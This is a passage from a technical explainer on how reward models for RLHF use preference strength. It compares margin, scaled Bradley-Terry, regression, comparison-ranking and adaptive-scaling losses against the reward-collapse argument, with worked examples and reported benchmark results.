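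To see what this changes, suppose a labeller ranks three stories and rates each one "better" than the next, a margin of 2 both times. The labeller also ranks three answers about New Zealand's capital: a helpful sentence naming Wellington, the bare word "Wellington", and "Sydney". The sentence is slightly better than the bare word (margin 1), which is significantly better than "Sydney" (margin 3). With scores between 0 and 1 and differences multiplied by 4, the outer scores are 1 and 0, as before. The middle score $r$ maximises

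$$\log\sigma\big(4(1-r)-m_{12}\big)+\log\sigma\big(4r-m_{23}\big),$$

where $m_{12}$ and $m_{23}$ are the margins for the two neighbouring pairs. The two terms balance when the expressions inside the sigmoids are equal, so

$$r=\frac12+\frac{m_{23}-m_{12}}{8}.$$

(This example and the other calculations in this section are the author's own, except where a source is named.)

| Prompt | Margins | Plain loss | Margin loss |
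|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 2, 2 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 0.50, 0 |
| Capital | 1, 3 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |

The argument for reward collapse no longer holds under the margin loss, because each prompt's term in the objective now includes its own ratings. A flexible model that reaches the optimum gives the two prompts different reward distributions. Prompts with the same ranking and the same ratings still get the same distribution. A margin that is equal for every pair on every prompt would restore complete collapse.

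Margins also remove the symmetry in the scores, which was a problem when most answers were right. Suppose three of four ranked answers are correct, with a margin of 0 between correct answers and 3 between a correct answer and the wrong one. The best scores are then 1, 1, 0.74 and 0, compared with 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0 under the plain loss.

On a bounded interval, though, the ratings affect only the relative spacing within a prompt. Three stories that differ slightly (margins 1 and 1) and three that differ greatly (margins 3 and 3) both get scores of 1, 0.50 and 0, because the top and bottom scores always move to the ends of the interval.

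*Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly. The margin also pushed the scores towards a "binary split pattern". That pattern describes all the test responses together, so it doesn't show whether scores became more polarised for factual prompts than for open-ended ones. The same split would be wrong for open-ended prompts such as requests for stories.

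The ratings do contain useful information. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's helpfulness test set, but on 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. Labels in the weakest category may therefore be close to arbitrary. Setting the margin to zero for these pairs leaves the plain loss, which still falls as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens.

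### Weights instead of margins

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, from the chip company NVIDIA, introduced a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which moves the strength outside the logarithm:

$$-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with $m=3$ counts as if it appeared three times in the data. This weighting also breaks the prompt-independence argument when a prompt has three or more ranked completions, though less strongly than a margin does. In the example about New Zealand's capital, the middle score is 0.66 instead of 0.75.

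However, HelpSteer2-Preference and Llama 2 both use a single pair per prompt, and in that case the effect depends on what limits the scores. The table compares the best gaps for a slight preference ($m=1$) and a strong one ($m=3$). The last column uses the squared-score penalty from the earlier example, with a weight of 0.01.

| Loss | Scores between 0 and 1 | No ceiling, late in training | Squared-score penalty |
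|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 and 1 | equal gaps | 3.36 and 3.36 |
| Margin | 1 and 1 | strong pair wider by 2 | 4.14 and 5.79 |
| Scaled | 1 and 1 | strong pair wider by 1.10 | 3.36 and 4.24 |

When scores must lie between 0 and 1, neither the margin nor the weight changes the usual gap of 1. The results for scores without a ceiling assume two pairs with independent features of equal size. Here the margin adds $m$ to the strong pair's gap and the weight adds $\log m$. Both pairs' gaps keep growing during training, so the strong pair's lead becomes a smaller share of its gap. Only the penalty gives the two pairs different gaps at a finite optimum.

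### Regression on ratings

Regression discards the comparison altogether. Annotators rate each completion separately, and the reward model learns to predict the rating $s$ by minimising

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

With regression on ratings, the best reward for each completion is its rating. If seven of eight answers about Wellington are rated 4 and the other is rated 0, those are the best rewards, and if all eight stories are rated 3, they can all get a 3. The argument for reward collapse therefore doesn't apply to regression, even when each prompt has only one or two completions. Regression also puts different prompts on a common scale.

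However, a rating scale may be too coarse or too inconsistent to record real differences. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, but they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness rating. Regression on those ratings trains the reward model to give both responses the same score.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the methods on the same prompts and responses, with labels collected specifically for each kind of training. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The developers averaged the three most similar judgements, and removed pairs whose annotators disagreed widely or whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 training pairs. The filtering was important because annotators often disagreed about how strong a preference was. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw labels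 to 0.878 after filtering. The filtering also removed many of the pairs that would have taught the model to keep the gaps between rewards small.

The reward models, all built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had these overall scores on RewardBench:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
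| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Extrapolating the weight changes from the second stage of the combined method raised its score to 94.1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that regression and Bradley-Terry training perform about equally well when each uses all the information in its labels. Adding the margin left the overall score unchanged, but it raised accuracy on safety from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered accuracy on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8.

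These accuracy scores show that strength information can improve the order of the rewards, but not that the spread differs appropriately between prompts.

### Ranking the comparisons

People who disagree about what "much better" means may still agree on which of two preferences is stronger. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this by ranking whole comparisons. Their method sorts a group of pairs by preference strength and applies the Plackett-Luce model to the reward gaps. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the gaps from the strongest preference to the weakest, training maximises

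$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{s_l}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary pair with a gap of zero, ranked last, so the loss pushes every real pair's gap above zero. With only one pair in the group, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Because a group can include pairs from different prompts, the objective no longer splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Suppose one group contains a pair of answers about New Zealand's capital and a pair of stories, with the capital pair ranked as the stronger preference. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the gaps that optimize the objective are 1 for the capital pair and 0.66 for the story pair. Margins and weights could not produce that difference with bounded scores and one pair per prompt.

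Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Ranking comparisons by how far the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" instead raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

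They also propose the Pearson Distance Correlation, which measures whether a model has learned the distances between rewards as well as their order. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true absolute difference in utility with the predicted one. A value of 1 means that the predicted distances are proportional to the true ones, apart from a constant. In simulations with known utilities, their method scored significantly higher on this measure than the plain loss. Real datasets rarely include true utilities, so the main results for MultiPref are accuracies.

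### A scale learned from binary labels

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to avoid collecting strengths at all. They criticise the remedy of Song and colleagues because it requires labels for question types and might fail on questions with both open and closed parts. Their loss gives each pair its own scale $\tau$:

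$$\min_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\Big[-\tau\log\sigma\Big(\frac{z}{\tau}\Big)+\rho\tau\Big],$$

where $z$ is the gap between the preferred and rejected scores, and $\rho$ is a constant that controls how readily the scale grows. At each training step, an inner calculation finds the best $\tau$ for the pair, and the reward model then updates its weights using that value.

In Hong and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the scale $\tau$ depends on how strongly people agree. If a fraction $p$ prefers the first completion, the best reward gap is $\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with $\tau$ at its upper limit for clear preferences and at its lower limit for ambiguous ones. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and $\rho=-0.365$, a 60% preference gets a gap of 0.04 and a 95% preference gets 14.7, compared with 0.41 and 2.94 under the plain loss. They acknowledge that $p$ is not available in practice.

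With one binary label per pair, the only remaining input to the calculation of $\tau$ is the model's current gap. Two pairs with the same gap always get the same scale, whatever their prompts. Minimising over $\tau$ therefore produces a single utility function for every pair,

$$U(z)=\max_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\Big[\tau\log\sigma\Big(\frac{z}{\tau}\Big)-\rho\tau\Big].$$

This function is increasing and concave. With the settings above, its slope falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of 0.2, then stays constant up to a gap of 10. The ordinary log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.45 at 0.2 and under 0.01 at 5. The new function therefore gives a weaker gradient than the log-sigmoid for pairs with small positive gaps and a stronger one for pairs with large gaps.

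The method seems to fit a utility function to each pair, but the argument for reward collapse still applies. If scores lay between 0 and 1, the same settings would give any four ranked completions the scores 1, 0.88, 0.12 and 0, whether the prompt asked for a story or a fact.

It could still help before training reaches that optimum. If features shared across many comparisons have already given clear preferences wider gaps, the loss amplifies the difference. The experiments fit this explanation. On a simulated walking task called Ant, the learned scale rose steadily with the true difference in reward. The model learned smaller gaps for ambiguous pairs and larger gaps for clear pairs than it did with the plain loss. On a summarisation dataset, the scale was positively correlated with annotators' confidence, which was not used in training.

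With the reward models, average returns rose on all three simulated robot tasks, from 2,918 to 3,177 on Ant, from 2,724 to 2,875 on HalfCheetah and from 1,325 to 1,692 on Hopper. Preference accuracy hardly changed. In the language experiments, Hong and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their version won more comparisons than ordinary DPO on summarisation and dialogue, with Claude 2 as the judge. The robot tasks have no prompts, and the language experiments didn't compare open-ended prompts with closed-ended ones, so neither tests whether the method reduces reward collapse.

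Other methods also estimate the strength of preferences instead of asking people for it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses estimated strengths as margins. This brought only minor gains on pairs with strong preferences but clearer gains when applied to all the data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticizes two earlier methods for taking the strength of a preference from a reward model trained only on which response was preferred. It collects new data by asking people how much they would pay for the better response.

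### Large and consistent differences

Training may also go better when all the preferences in a dataset are strong. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, compare the loss from a single binary label with the expected loss if many people judged the pair. For a pair whose preferred response wins with probability $p$ and leads by $z$, the squared difference between the two losses is $(1-p)^2z^2$. They average this over the dataset to get

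$$\big[\operatorname{Var}(p)+(1-\mathbb{E}\,p)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}[z^2],$$

and conclude that the error is smaller when preferences are stronger and more uniform.

Splitting the average into these two factors is valid only if $p$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated, but a good reward model assigns larger reward gaps to clearer preferences. If $p=\sigma(z)$, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error is nearly the same for a 60% preference (0.026) as for a 95% preference (0.022), and it is largest at about 78%. The theory therefore supports the conclusion less clearly than the formula suggests.

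The experiments by Lin and colleagues give better support. They trained a first reward model on binary labels, measured the gap between its rewards for the two responses in each pair, and trained a second reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used the second model to train a language model, and GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with the preferred ones in the test data.

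| Language model | Win rate, all data | Best win rate, random subset | Best win rate, widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. The advantage may be somewhat inflated because both subset columns show the best result from several subset sizes. Performance fell when the filter kept too little data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the model learning an overly simple preference.

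A separate check suggests that the first model's gaps reflected how clear the preferences were. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. All 12 judgments agreed for over half of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, and for less than 40% of those in the fifth with the narrowest.

The filter doesn't give different prompts different reward distributions, and may make them more alike. For Llama-2-7B, the best subset had a larger average gap than the full data (1.89 compared with 1.28) and a smaller variance (0.93 compared with 1.13). Removing weak preferences could also remove most of the evidence that some responses to an open-ended prompt are almost equally good. On the test set, training on filtered data increased the models' implied confidence in their preferences but left their accuracy about the same. The better win rates therefore suggest that wide, uniform gaps can help training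 even if they discard information about preference strength.

### What developers use

No single method has become standard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. NVIDIA kept the scaled loss and used it in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) to train conventional reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model trained with rated margins. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is still to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected completion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also bases reward-model training on the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

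A limited search found no study of these methods that reports the spread of rewards separately for open-ended and closed-ended prompts. The closest figures describe whole datasets. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the rewards from its best model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench responses. That range could come from large gaps between responses to the same prompt, different average rewards across prompts, or a few extreme responses.
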